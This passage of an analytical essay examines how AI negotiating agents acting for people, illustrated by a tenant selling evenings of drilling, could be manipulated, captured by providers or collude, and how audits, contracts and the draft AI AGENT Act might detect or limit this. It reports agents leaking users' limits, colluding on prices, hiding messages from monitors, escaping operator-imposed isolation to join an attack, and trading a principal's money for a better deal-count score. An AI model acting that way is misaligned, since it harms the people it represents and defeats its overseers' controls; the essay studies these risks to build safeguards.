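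Suppose Maya's agent accepts €40 from a contractor for an evening of drilling, the lowest price her mandate allows. The contractor's agent may have deceived hers, her agent's provider may have built it to favour contractors, the two agents may have colluded, or €40 may have been the best price she could get.

Jenkins and colleagues use "manipulation" to mean covertly undermining someone's decision-making, often by exploiting a weakness the person isn't aware of. Persuasion appeals openly to the person's ability to think the matter over. Suppose the contractor's agent tells Maya's agent that the tenant upstairs accepted €40. This is persuasion if it is true, and manipulation if the contractor's agent made the tenant up. Jenkins and colleagues separately list the influence of advertisers, platforms and developers, who can shape an agent through default settings and commercial incentives without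 attacking it. Capture usually begins with this kind of influence.

One can tell these explanations apart by replaying the negotiation with one thing changed each time. The tester could correct every false statement that Maya's agent relied on. Or he could keep the contractor but replace his agent with one that bargains only for him and offers Maya's agent nothing else. Or he could replace Maya's agent with a loyal, competent one that has the same facts. The price should then change as follows:

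| What happened | False statements corrected | Contractor's agent replaced | Maya's agent replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest compromise | About the same | About the same | About the same |
| Manipulation | Rises | Rises | Rises if the new agent sees through the lie |
| Capture | Stays low | Stays low | Rises |
| Collusion | Stays low | Rises | Rises |

A colluding agent sells cheaply because of what the other agent does in return, whereas a captured agent is biased by its provider and would sell cheaply to this contractor whatever software he used.

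Maya couldn't run this test herself because it requires access to both agents. It also requires many replays, since a language model may answer differently each time. Even then, the test can't distinguish capture from incompetence, because an agent that haggles badly accepts low prices from everyone. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) describes two failures of this kind, using the example of an agent selling a used car. In leakage, the buyer asks for the seller's minimum and the agent tells him. In capitulation, the agent reveals nothing but gives in as soon as the buyer threatens to walk away.

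Leakage can push a price down to the minimum without any collusion, as it did in Liu's benchmark. It isn't confined to small models. In a rental negotiation that *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 disclosed its user's budget and the constraints on her lease. A run of deals at €40 is therefore a reason to look for collusion, but doesn't prove that it happened.

### What the €40 floor costs

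Suppose an evening of drilling costs Maya €35 in disturbance and is worth €120 to the contractor, leaving a gain of €85 to share. A price of €77.50 would split it equally, giving each of them €42.50. If both agents always settle at her €40 floor, Maya gains €5 an evening and the contractor gains €80. She gains €37.50 less an evening than under the equal split, even though every grant stays within her mandate.

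Over three evenings a month, she loses €112.50. A human assistant who sold evenings too cheaply would harm only one household, but if the agents of 10,000 households did the same, the households would lose €1.125 million a month in total. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) makes a similar point about corporate purchasing. Agents can bargain with suppliers that a company couldn't afford to negotiate with one by one, so both the gains and the systematic errors multiply across transactions.

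Maya has no right to an equal split, and a contractor with other work that evening might honestly bargain her down to €60. The contractors keep the €1.125 million, so it isn't wasted. But few households would notice the loss, because each had approved €40 as a price. In Project Deal, people rated deals made by the weaker agent as fair as those made by the stronger one.

Every euro Maya loses on the price goes to the contractor, so two agents that each pursued only their own principal's money would have no reason to collude on price. Maya's agent would gain from colluding only if it pursued something besides her interests, such as a favour in another negotiation, a better score for closing deals or a benefit to its provider.

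### Side deals between agents

The most straightforward way for agents to collude is an explicit bargain. Suppose another tenant in the building, whose agent comes from the same provider as Maya's, won't accept less than €115. The contractor's agent offers to pay that if Maya's agent accepts €40 for her evening. The two tenants together receive €155, the same as from two equal splits, but the other tenant's extra money comes out of Maya's share. Neither Maya nor the contractor authorised the exchange, and each deal looks normal by itself.

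In an experiment Andon Labs published in 2026, language models that could communicate with each other colluded to fix prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) also found that pricing agents built on language models can collude. In both cases, the collusion helped the businesses the models represented, whereas agents negotiating for a person could collude against that person. Agents can also hide messages in text that looks innocent, so a clean transcript wouldn't rule out a side deal.

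Agents may coordinate even when their operator has tried to keep them apart. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's offices. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Some risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments meant to produce information for the group.

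The agents' willingness to risk an assigned task for other agents is the most worrying detail for Maya, because her price is part of a task she has assigned. But all of these agents worked for one company, and none represented a person whose interests conflicted with those of another agent's principal. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they shared an interest in fooling the program that scored them. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The incident shows that agents can overcome a separation their operator relied on, but it does not show whether agents for opposing principals would help each other.

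### Coordination without an agreement

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly may not need to exchange messages to collude. Economists call this tacit collusion and have mostly studied it among sellers. In a standard model, the repeated Bertrand game, sellers set prices simultaneously in each round, and buyers favour whoever is cheaper. The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing only its own price. Sellers can keep prices above that level if each expects that cutting its price would start a price war.

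Suppose that a single cut ends the high prices for good. A seller earns C a round while prices stay high, D in the round when it undercuts the other, and N in every round of the price war that follows. Keeping the price high pays if

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

Here δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the seller puts on the next round's profit compared with this round's. If C is €10, D is €18 and N is €6, δ has to be at least 8/12, or about 0.67. A less patient seller would take the €18.

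Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that software can learn such behaviour by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different prices and keeps a running estimate of how profitable each one is. Two such programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without being told to cooperate. When one cut its price, the other responded with its own cuts, which faded over several rounds. Critics doubted that businesses would use these programs, because they needed a long and costly training period and competitors could easily exploit them.

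German petrol stations provide some evidence from a real market. They widely adopted pricing software in 2017, and a study cited by Hammond and colleagues found that profit margins then rose by 9% in areas with competition generally and by 28% in areas with two competing stations. Margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. This pattern strongly suggests collusion, but it comes from price data, which doesn't show how the software arrived at those prices.

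Language models need no special training to set prices. Fish and colleagues had two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds per run, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. The agents saw each other's past prices but had no other way to communicate. Both sets of instructions told them to maximise long-run profit. One also warned them not to do anything that would undermine profitability, while the other reminded them that lower prices usually sell more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets. They rose further with the warning, and the sellers' combined profit came close to a monopolist's.

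Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in the agents' written plans mentioned price wars, and most of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such a plan affects prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation to an earlier round, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and reran it from there. The agent then charged more. The main results also held with a much newer model, GPT-5.2. When asked directly, ChatGPT said it wouldn't help a merchant collude, so a merchant who checked this way could be falsely reassured.

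Later experiments found that this kind of collusion can break down easily. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model that anyone can download. Two agents told to pursue long-run profit charged about 22% more than the competitive price. The figure fell to 10% when one of them pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its competitor's past prices. Three agents pursuing long-run profit charged 36% more than the competitive price, but four charged only 11% more and five only 3% more. Pairing a large model with a small one made almost no difference, because the large model led on price and the small one followed.

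The way a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. In the experiments reported in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), the cheaper seller won every customer, which normally drives prices down to cost. Agents that chose a price every round, after reading the full record of both sides' prices, could still keep prices high. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and periodically updated a set of probabilities for choosing among prices, moved towards the competitive level when they played each other. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. They conclude that an auditor who examined only an agent's model and instructions would miss part of the cause of high prices.

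In these experiments, high prices benefited the sellers, and the buyers who paid them had no agents, so no agent could betray the person it represented. But the experiments do show that agents can learn a pattern nobody asked for by dealing with each other repeatedly, which could also happen between Maya's agent and the contractor's. Suppose both agents score a point for each completed deal. The deal always goes through when Maya's agent asks for €40, but only seven times in ten when it asks for €77.50, because the contractor's agent stalls. Maya would gain an average of €29.75 an evening (0.7 × €42.50) from the higher price, compared with €5 from the lower one. But her agent scores an average of 0.7 points with the higher price and a full point with the lower one, so it learns to ask for €40.

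Maya's agent gives up her money to raise its score, and the contractor's agent has learned to reward it for doing so. From the outside, this looks like hard bargaining by the contractor's agent. Keppo and colleagues' results suggest that such patterns would be less stable among a mix of different agents, but there would be little variety if thousands of households used copies of the same one.

### Agents that reason alike

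If Maya and the contractor use agents built on the same model, the agents may coordinate the first time they meet. Hammond and colleagues explain this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. A player facing someone very similar might conclude that they will both make the same choice, so it should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. Agents that coordinate this way make matching choices because of a shared cause, such as the same training, so an investigator may find no messages between them.

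This needn't hurt Maya. Two similar agents might both see €77.50 as the obvious price and avoid haggling. She loses only if their shared reasoning favours another outcome, such as whichever price they can agree on fastest within both mandates.

The experiments so far don't show which of these would happen. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot. They told the models either that they were playing another AI agent or that they were playing themselves. What the models were told affected how much they cooperated, but the direction of the effect varied by setting. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) instead gave models a score for how similar their opponent was. Some modern models responded consistently across different games, but models differed drastically from each other. When models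 had to judge similarity themselves from another model's written reasoning, they systematically rated that reasoning as very similar to their own. An agent might therefore cooperate with another because it overestimates how similar they are.

In both studies, all the players could gain from cooperating. Neither study tested agents that had to protect a client's minimum price from a near-copy of themselves.

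### One provider on both sides

If one provider supplies both agents, it may hold Maya's €40 minimum and the contractor's €120 maximum on the same servers. How it uses them probably depends on how it earns money. A 5% commission would bring in €3.88 from a deal at €77.50 but only €2 from a deal at €40, so the provider would earn more from higher prices. With a flat fee for each completed deal, the price wouldn't matter to the provider as long as the agents agreed. And if contractors choose the provider that gets them the lowest prices, it has a reason to favour them over Maya, since a contractor may book hundreds of evenings a year and Maya sells three a month.

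If the provider instructs Maya's agent to give way, this is capture. Collusion could arise without such an instruction if the provider trains both agents together to close as many deals as possible. The agents might learn to settle on whatever terms they can reach fastest, and Maya's minimum would be easy to agree on if both could see it.

Companies can also profit from an agent's weaknesses without any agreement between them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a shopping platform with six sellers and one AI agent that bought for consumers. The platform chose how to rank the products, and the sellers chose how to describe them. Both learned by trial and error which choices were most profitable, over 20,000 rounds in each of 100 trials. When both could learn, consumers' benefit, measured as product quality minus price, fell by 37% compared with a fair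 market, and it fell in every trial. When only the platform could learn, it fell by 27%. When only the sellers could learn, it rose by almost 10%, because the better sellers could afford the better descriptions and the platform still ranked products by quality.

The consumer's agent did not collude under the definition used here, because it was the target and got nothing in return. The agent was also a fixed formula whose biases Affonso set to match measurements of real language models, so the size of the loss depends on those settings. The simulation is still relevant to a provider that runs a marketplace for drilling, because the provider would decide which offer Maya's agent sees first. Affonso cites a study in which shopping agents favoured the first proposal they received so strongly that responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage that better quality did.

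### A shared habit of agreeing

Agents may also collude by being too agreeable with each other. Developers train language models to be helpful and agreeable. A provider can also easily advertise the share of its agents' negotiations that end in a deal, but measuring how many deals the agents were right to refuse is much harder.

Suppose Maya has an early flight, so an evening of drilling would cost her €60 instead of €35. The contractor is nearly finished, so the evening is worth only €45 to him, and no price could benefit them both. The agents still settle at €50, which leaves Maya €10 worse off and the contractor €5 worse off. Both agents record a success because the price is above her minimum and below his maximum.

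A loyal agent in either one's place would refuse, and there would be no deal. This distinguishes the shared habit from the simpler fault of an agent that gives in to everyone. It is also the hardest kind of collusion to blame on anyone, since neither agent hid anything, neither principal gained, and many people would call the exchange cooperative. Good evidence shows that individual agents give in too easily, but researchers have hardly studied what happens when the agents on both sides do.

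### Does the consent survive?

Suppose the agents settle at €40 while Maya and the contractor are asleep. The grant is within her mandate, but no person helped choose €40 over €77.50. Has Maya consented to the drilling?

One answer is that Maya consented when she wrote the mandate. It allowed contractors to drill until 22:00 for at least €40, and this contractor is doing that. People can consent to bad bargains, and someone who buys your bicycle for half its value hasn't stolen it. Even at €40, Maya is €5 better off than she would have been with a quiet evening. This view also protects the contractor. He can check whether her agent had authority to accept €40, but not what it was trying to achieve, so he could never safely start work if a hidden motive might undo the agreement. Maya also set the range, so it is an exaggeration to say that no human will shaped the terms.

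This view is weak because Maya used "at least €40" to set the point at which her agent should walk away, not the price it should ask for. If she had pinned up a notice offering evenings at €40, the price would have been her choice. But she gave the figure privately to an agent that she expected to bargain for more. Jenkins and colleagues criticise consent systems that treat permission as a single event, and observe that the same authorisation may carry different weight on different days. Maya chose €40 believing it would rarely be the price, so if her agent never tries for more, it isn't using the figure as she intended.

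The second view is that Maya gave her agent the power to consent on the condition that it acted for her, so her consent fails when the agent colludes. English law offers some support, since courts let a client undo a contract if the other side secretly paid her agent, even if the agent had authority to accept those terms. The test for discretionary consent, which replaces the agent with another that is honest and competent, also supports this view. A loyal replacement would usually have got more than €40, so the price depends on something besides Maya's will and the facts.

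But loyalty is a matter of degree. If loyal agents get €70 on average, it would be odd to say that one which averages €65 can't give consent. A loyal but clumsy agent might sell every evening for €40. Maya would lose just as much money, yet most people would say that she had consented and chosen a poor agent. Defenders of this view therefore have to look at what the agent was trying to achieve. That is very hard to establish, and Critch's measure of infiltration doesn't help, because it can be zero for a disloyal agent. The contractor may know nothing about this, and it seems harsh to say that he wronged Maya by drilling when he had every reason to think he had permission.

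On a third view, Maya's consent depends on whether she had a real chance to refuse, not on her agent's motives. She must have been able to learn the terms before the drilling began, understand them and say no without a penalty. This fits Critch's idea that boundaries protect people's ability to walk away from a negotiation. It also means that nobody has to prove collusion. If Maya sees on Monday that her agent has accepted €40 to allow drilling on Tuesday, and she can cancel with one tap, she has some control over the result however the agents reached it.

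Collusion can make Maya's chance to refuse much less useful. €40 looks like an ordinary price, so she has no reason to refuse it. If she does refuse, she gets a quiet evening, but not the €77.50 that a loyal agent might have won. If every agent she could switch to also settles at the minimum, her only options are to refuse or accept €40. Jenkins and colleagues treat coercion as restricting a person's acceptable alternatives. Nobody has threatened Maya, but the more widely agents collude, the closer her situation comes to coercion in this sense. Having a chance to refuse is also not the same as giving permission. If she is asleep when the message arrives, her silence adds nothing to what she had already authorised.

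I would resolve this by separating the noise from the price.

 

Maya had already decided to accept an evening of drilling for €40. On an ordinary evening, the collusion doesn't change that preference, only how she and the contractor divide the gain. Her consent to the noise therefore stands, and the contractor doesn't wrong her by drilling. But she has a claim to the extra money a loyal agent would have got her. The provider should pay it, or the contractor if he knew about the collusion or his own agent took part in it.

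The evening before her flight is different, because Maya never decided that she would accept drilling on such an evening for €50. She left it to her agent to judge whether she would want it, and the agent used that judgement to close a deal. Her consent rests only on her trust in the agent, so if the agent wasn't acting for her, the consent fails even though it was within the mandate she gave. A contractor who relied on it in good faith deserves to be excused, but he should stop drilling when she objects.

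Colluding agents can't consent to the robot's visit in this way as long as Maya's mandate requires every robot request to go to her, because they have no discretion to misuse. They could still agree on a misleading description of the visit and show it to her. Her signature would then protect her no better than her agent's, because she would be agreeing to something other than what the contractor planned to do.

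## Detecting and limiting collusion

If Maya hired a person to sell her evenings, the contractor could bribe that person to accept €40. Economists have studied how to prevent such bribes since the 1980s. Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) models an owner, a worker and a supervisor who can sometimes see how easy the worker's job is. The owner would pay the worker less if she knew the job was easy, so the worker has a reason to pay the supervisor to keep quiet. The supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it. Tirole's remedy is a collusion-proof contract, in which the owner pays the supervisor at least as much for handing over the evidence as the worker could offer for hiding it.

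Maya's representative is in the supervisor's position. He may find out that the contractor would pay €77.50, and he can either get that price for her or accept €40 and tell her it was the best he could do. The lower price saves the contractor €37.50, so he would pay a bribe of up to that amount. But a bribe has to stay secret, no court will enforce it, and it may take the form of a favour that the representative values less than cash. If half the value disappears in this way, the bribe is worth €18.75 to him, and honesty has to be worth at least as much:

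reward for honesty ≥ k × S

Here S is what collusion saves the contractor and k is the share of a bribe's value that reaches the representative. Maya could meet the condition by giving him half of everything he negotiates above €40. At €77.50 he would earn €18.75 and she would keep €58.75, which is much better than €40. She could instead threaten him with a loss if she catches him colluding. If she had a 5% chance of catching him, that loss would need to be €375.

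If bribes lost no value (k = 1), she would have to give him the whole €37.50, and honesty would leave her no better off than collusion. So she benefits from anything that makes bribes harder to pay.

The figure of one half is only an assumption. Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort showed in *Collusion under Asymmetric Information* (1997) that secrets between colluders can make collusion harder. A contractor who doesn't know how small a bribe the representative would take may offer too little and be refused. In a later model by Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, the cost of colluding depends on how much is at stake, how accurate the supervisor's information is and how much he dislikes risk. These obstacles may be smaller for software. Two copies of one model can probably each predict what the other would accept, and one can easily repay the other with a favour in another negotiation.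 For AI agents, k could therefore be close to 1.

Leonardo Felli and a co-author propose paying a colluding party to walk out and report what it learned in the secret talks, which makes the other party more reluctant to start them. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds the case of a supervisor who takes money to stop monitoring. Maya's agent could similarly avoid asking what other contractors would pay, which would leave no lies or hidden offers in its records as evidence.

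### Making the provider care

Maya can't apply Tirole's remedy directly to her agent, because the agent keeps no pay. The closest thing it has to a wage is the score the provider uses to train it. If the provider scored the agent on how much Maya gains instead of how many deals it closes, the agent would have less reason to settle at €40. But the provider chooses the score, so the provider needs an incentive to base it on Maya's gains.

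A commission on everything above Maya's minimum might work for an individual but is less promising for a company. Companies can pay each other by invoice and call a bribe a marketing fee, so the bribe loses very little of its value. Maya would have to give the provider almost everything above €40 to outbid the contractor.

Penalties are cheaper for her, but they would have to be large. Suppose contractors save €1.125 million a month when 10,000 households' evenings sell at €40, and they pass half of that on to the provider. The provider then makes €6.75 million a year from disloyalty. If a regulator has a one in ten chance of discovering this each year, the fine has to be at least €67.5 million, or €6,750 per household, to cancel one year's profit.

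A lawsuit by Maya won't supply that threat, because she loses €112.50 a month and doesn't know it. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, makes the same point about private lawsuits in general, since users can't see this kind of disloyalty and each of them usually loses little. American senators have started to discuss making companies pay for what their agents do, but they have in mind harms other than a badly sold evening. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill on liability for attacks by AI agents.

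### Five safeguards and their costs

Maya and the contractor could agree to use agents from different providers. No company would then hold both her minimum and his maximum, or train the two agents together. But one of them may have to give up a preferred agent. If three providers had 50%, 30% and 20% of the market, two people who met at random would share a provider 38% of the time. The safeguard fails if both providers license the same underlying model. It may also fail when the models differ, since Keppo and colleagues found that pairing a large model with a small one hardly lowered the prices that sellers' agents charged.

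Keeping Maya's minimum secret is easier. The program that enforces her limits could store it and tell her own agent only whether a proposed deal is acceptable. An agent that doesn't know her minimum is €40 can't reveal it or settle there out of habit. It could still find the minimum by trial and error. If the minimum is a whole number of euros from 0 to 127, seven yes-or-no answers are enough, so the program should allow only a few attempts per request. Maya would lose some deals this way, because the agent might hold out for €50 when the contractor's final offer was €45. Over time, the contractor could also work out her minimum from the lowest price she had accepted.

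She could check a random tenth of the deals herself before they become binding. With 36 evenings a year, the chance that she would check none is 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. A separate program should pick the deals after the agents have settled the terms, so that the agent can't behave well only on the deals she will check. The contractor would have to wait for her reply on one deal in ten, and she would have to think about those deals.

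Reviewing a sample works better for catching unwanted noise than for catching low prices. Maya will see the mistake at once if the sample includes the evening before her flight. But she won't notice that €40 is too low for an ordinary Tuesday unless she can also see what similar evenings sold for. If she approves out of habit, she will miss both problems.

An outside auditor could replay negotiations with one agent replaced, which Maya can't do. This costs money, and the auditor would read private messages from both sides. It also brings back Tirole's problem, because the auditor is another representative whom somebody can bribe. Even without a bribe, an auditor chosen and paid by the provider has a reason to favor it, because the auditor wants to be hired again.

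There is good evidence that changing how auditors are hired, paid and checked makes their reports more truthful. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues described an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there usually hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. A regulator could assign auditors to AI providers in the same way, although an agent's loyalty is much harder to measure than pollution.

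The remaining safeguard is for many people to pool the terms their agents agreed to. A tenants' association might find that one provider's customers get €44 for an evening while everyone else gets €63. No single tenant could see that gap. The association would have to allow for differences in hours and noise. Its records would also show when people had agreed to put up with drilling, which may hint at when they are out.

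Publishing the prices could also make collusion easier. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year, probably because the firms could see when a rival undercut them. Contractors could use a public list of evening prices to coordinate on a low price, so the association should give each tenant a comparison without publishing the list. Even then, a comparison only shows who does worse than average, so it would not reveal a problem if every provider's agents settled too low.

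### A test on 800 requests

Suppose an auditor suspects that a provider's personal agents say yes too readily. She collects 800 similar requests for evening drilling and splits them at random into two samples of 400. The personal agent answers one sample and grants 70%. An independent agent with the same mandate answers the other and grants 60%. Two random samples would differ a little even if the agents were equally willing to say yes, and the standard error measures how much:

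standard error = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 400) ≈ 0.034

The difference of 0.10 is about 3 standard errors. If both agents had the same grant rate, a gap at least this large would occur only about three times in a thousand. So the auditor can be fairly confident that the personal agent grants these requests more often, by between 3 and 17 percentage points.

The auditor can't conclude from the gap that the agent colludes, because capture, manipulation or carelessness could also explain it. The independent agent might even be the one at fault, if it refuses evenings that people would have been glad to sell. To find out which agent is closer to what people want, the auditor needs those people's own answers to at least some of the requests.

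She can make this easier by giving both agents the same 400 requests. Suppose the personal agent alone grants 60 of them and the independent agent alone grants another 20. The difference is still 10 percentage points, but it is now about 4.5 standard errors, because requests that both agents answer alike no longer add noise. People then need to judge only the 80 requests on which the agents disagreed.

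To look for collusion in particular, the auditor should also vary which agent sends the requests. Suppose the gap is 10 points when the suspected contractor's agent sends them, but only 1 point when a neutral agent does. This suggests collusion or manipulation between the two agents rather than a general bias towards saying yes. But comparing two gaps takes much more data than measuring one. With 400 requests in each of the four groups, a difference of 9 points is less than 2 standard errors. She would need about 1,000 in each group for it to reach 3.

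Maya sells three evenings a month, so she would need 11 years to collect even 400 requests. Only someone who can see many people's requests can run the test. An auditor who examines 1,000 honest agents should expect about three of them to show a gap of at least 3 standard errors by chance, so one such result should prompt further investigation before any fine.

Grant rates also don't reveal the €40 problem, because a loyal agent would often grant the same evening at a higher price. The auditor should therefore compare prices too. If prices typically vary by about €20 from one evening to another, two samples of 400 deals would be enough to detect an average difference of a little over €4.

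The test can't detect a fault that the independent agent shares. If both agents run on the same model and it agrees too readily, both may grant 70%, and the auditor will see no difference. If the independent agent has half the fault, it grants 65%, and the gap of 5 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. Two products with different names may use the same model, so the auditor must know which model each one uses. Models from different companies may also have similar faults if their training was similar. The auditor can reduce this risk by including a comparison that involves no language model, such as a program with fixed rules or a group of people answering for themselves.

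### Who should owe the duty

A failed test matters more if the law gives the provider a duty to break. Genasci Smith and colleagues propose a duty of loyalty for the companies that develop and run consumer agents. They think legislation is necessary because courts are unlikely to derive the duty from existing agency law, which requires the principal to control the agent directly. They list at least four obligations:

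- Companies should disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee from the contractor.
- They should make sure the agent doesn't steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests.
- They should use what the agent learns only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else. A provider couldn't use Maya's minimum to help a contractor.
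- They should get the user's express consent before certain high-stakes actions.

Disclosure alone would do little for Maya. As Genasci Smith and colleagues note, it helps only people who have the time and skill to assess it and an alternative to switch to. A user also may not see the options her agent rejected. If Maya's provider told her that it "may receive fees from selected contractors", she still wouldn't know that she could have had €77.50.

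The proposed duty is deliberately narrow. It would cover only what a user has delegated, and it would start in sectors such as health care and finance, where similar duties already exist. It would probably not apply to evening drilling at first. The brief also recommends that companies report unauthorised actions, financial damage and serious departures from instructions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. That rule might not cover a sale at €40 either, because Maya's mandate allows it and nobody has noticed the damage.

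### The AI AGENT Act

A draft American bill would apply similar duties more widely. Senator Mark Warner released the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. It would let people choose an agent to act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million American customers, and the platform would have to admit the agent on the same terms as the user. The agent's provider would first have to register with the FTC.

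Under the draft, an agent managing a user's affairs may not benefit itself at her expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or go against her directions or reasonable expectations. It must act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that she can see. It may not pass its authority to another company's system without her specific permission. The provider must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and cannot remove these duties through its terms of service. That would close the main gap in ordinary agency law.

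The draft also addresses the incentive problem. When setting a fine, the FTC would have to count each affected user as a separate violation, so a small loss spread over 10,000 households could lead to a large penalty. Independent bodies could certify agents, and a certified provider would be presumed to comply unless evidence showed otherwise. A provider or platform couldn't own or control its certifier or supply most of the certifier's revenue. But a certifier with three equal clients would meet this requirement and still fear losing a third of its revenue.

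According to the U.S. Senate's record of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) analysed it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its current term ends in early January 2027, and Warner would then have to reintroduce it.

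Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, supports the aims but doubts that anyone can yet check whether an agent is faithful. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she shares the worry that models' explanations are unreliable, and adds that when several agents interact, it can be impossible to trace a bad outcome to one of them. This is a serious problem for proving a motive, but less serious for a test of outcomes like the one on 800 requests, which needs no explanation from either agent.

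Goodman also expects it to be hard to tell whether an agent has honestly misjudged what a user wants or is serving its provider. A statistical test helps only if the errors are mostly in one direction. An agent that misunderstands people should refuse some evenings they wanted to sell and grant some they didn't, whereas the errors of an agent serving whoever pays it should mostly favour the payer. But an honest agent that is too eager to please would also tend to agree too often.

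Goodman also worries that parts of the bill assume a more independent FTC than now exists, since the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may fire the heads of independent agencies. A provider could lose or keep its registration for political reasons unrelated to loyalty. Losing registration may also be a weak sanction, since, according to CyberScoop, the discussion draft would let the FTC strike violators off its list but not stop platforms from working with them.

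Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent with valid credentials exceeds its authority. The firm also warns that the bill's duties could strain businesses that depend on targeted advertising and push providers towards subscriptions or flat fees. A subscription would be better for Maya if it replaced the contractor's commission, although she would have to pay for it.

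Even in the United States, the bill would do little for her dealings with the contractor, because it covers what agents do on very large platforms and his booking system isn't one. If he hired her for evenings through a marketplace with 50 million customers, she could use her own agent instead of the marketplace's.

### Disloyal providers and disloyal deals

The duty of loyalty is aimed at a provider that profits from betraying its users. It fits less well when two honest providers release agents that learn to settle at €40 by dealing with each other. Neither company has taken a bribe, and Maya's agent gains nothing in the ordinary sense, so the ban on benefiting at her expense may not apply. Her lawyer would have to argue that the harm was foreseeable, or that the provider failed to take reasonable care. That argument becomes much stronger once an auditor has shown the provider a gap of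 3 standard errors and it has done nothing. The other remedies divide in a similar way:

| Remedy | Against a disloyal provider | Against collusion between loyal providers' agents |
|---|---|---|
| Different providers on each side | Doesn't stop Maya's provider taking commission | Helps if the models really differ |
| Secret minimum | Helps only if the provider can't see it | Makes €40 harder to settle on |
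| Random sample of grants | Helps if someone else draws the sample | Catches unwanted evenings better than low prices |
| Outside audit | Helps if the provider doesn't choose the auditor | Helps if the auditor can replay both agents |
| Comparing terms across people | Shows that one provider's customers do worse | Misses a pattern common to all providers |
| Duty of loyalty with fines | Removes the profit from betrayal | Does little without a duty of care |

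A disloyal provider will try to defeat any safeguard it controls, so someone else has to store the minimum, draw the sample and appoint the auditor. Loyal providers have no reason to resist these safeguards. They can also test their agents against each other before release, change a training score that rewards closing deals, and tell each other when they find signs of collusion. They should use invented customers for this work, because exchanging real prices could help contractors as Denmark's price list helped the concrete firms.

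These methods need many similar cases, so they suit drilling but not robot visits. Two agents might agree on a misleading description of a visit, and Maya may see only one such description in her life. The contractor should therefore sign the description himself and be liable if the robot does anything else. Maya's own lock and camera can record when the robot enters, where it goes and when it leaves, without relying on either agent.
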